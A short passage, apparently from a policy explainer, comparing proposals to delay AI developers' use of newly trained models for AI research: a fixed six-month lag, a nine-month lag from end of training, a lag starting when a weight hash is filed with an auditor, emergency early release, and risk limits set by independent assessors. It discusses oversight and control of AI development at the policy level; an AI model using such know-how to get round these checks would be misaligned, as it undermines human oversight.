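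Westover would rather use a fixed lag for now, such as a rule that developers can't use models made in the last six months for AI research. Case-by-case judgements might favour some companies for reasons unrelated to safety, or hold a developer back for too long. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues suggest a similar lag of about nine months from the end of training. Neither lag requires a definition of a generation or submissions that a reviewer could send back or leave in a queue. Continuous reinforcement learning makes the end of training hard to date, but annawang's version avoids this by starting the lag when the developer files a hash, a short fingerprint of the model's exact weights, with an auditor.

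A fixed six-month wait is predictable, but it is twice as long as the 90-day average for a queue with returned submissions, and it delays safe models as much as dangerous ones. A dangerous model also becomes available when the wait ends, unless somebody has the power to stop it. annawang would let the auditor release one named model early in an emergency, for example to counter another model that was already causing harm. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues think the ideal system would be a limit on risk enforced by independent assessors, because a developer with a strong safety case could then go faster. They rank it last of their four options because it needs more preparation and because a malicious or incompetent government could more easily abuse it.
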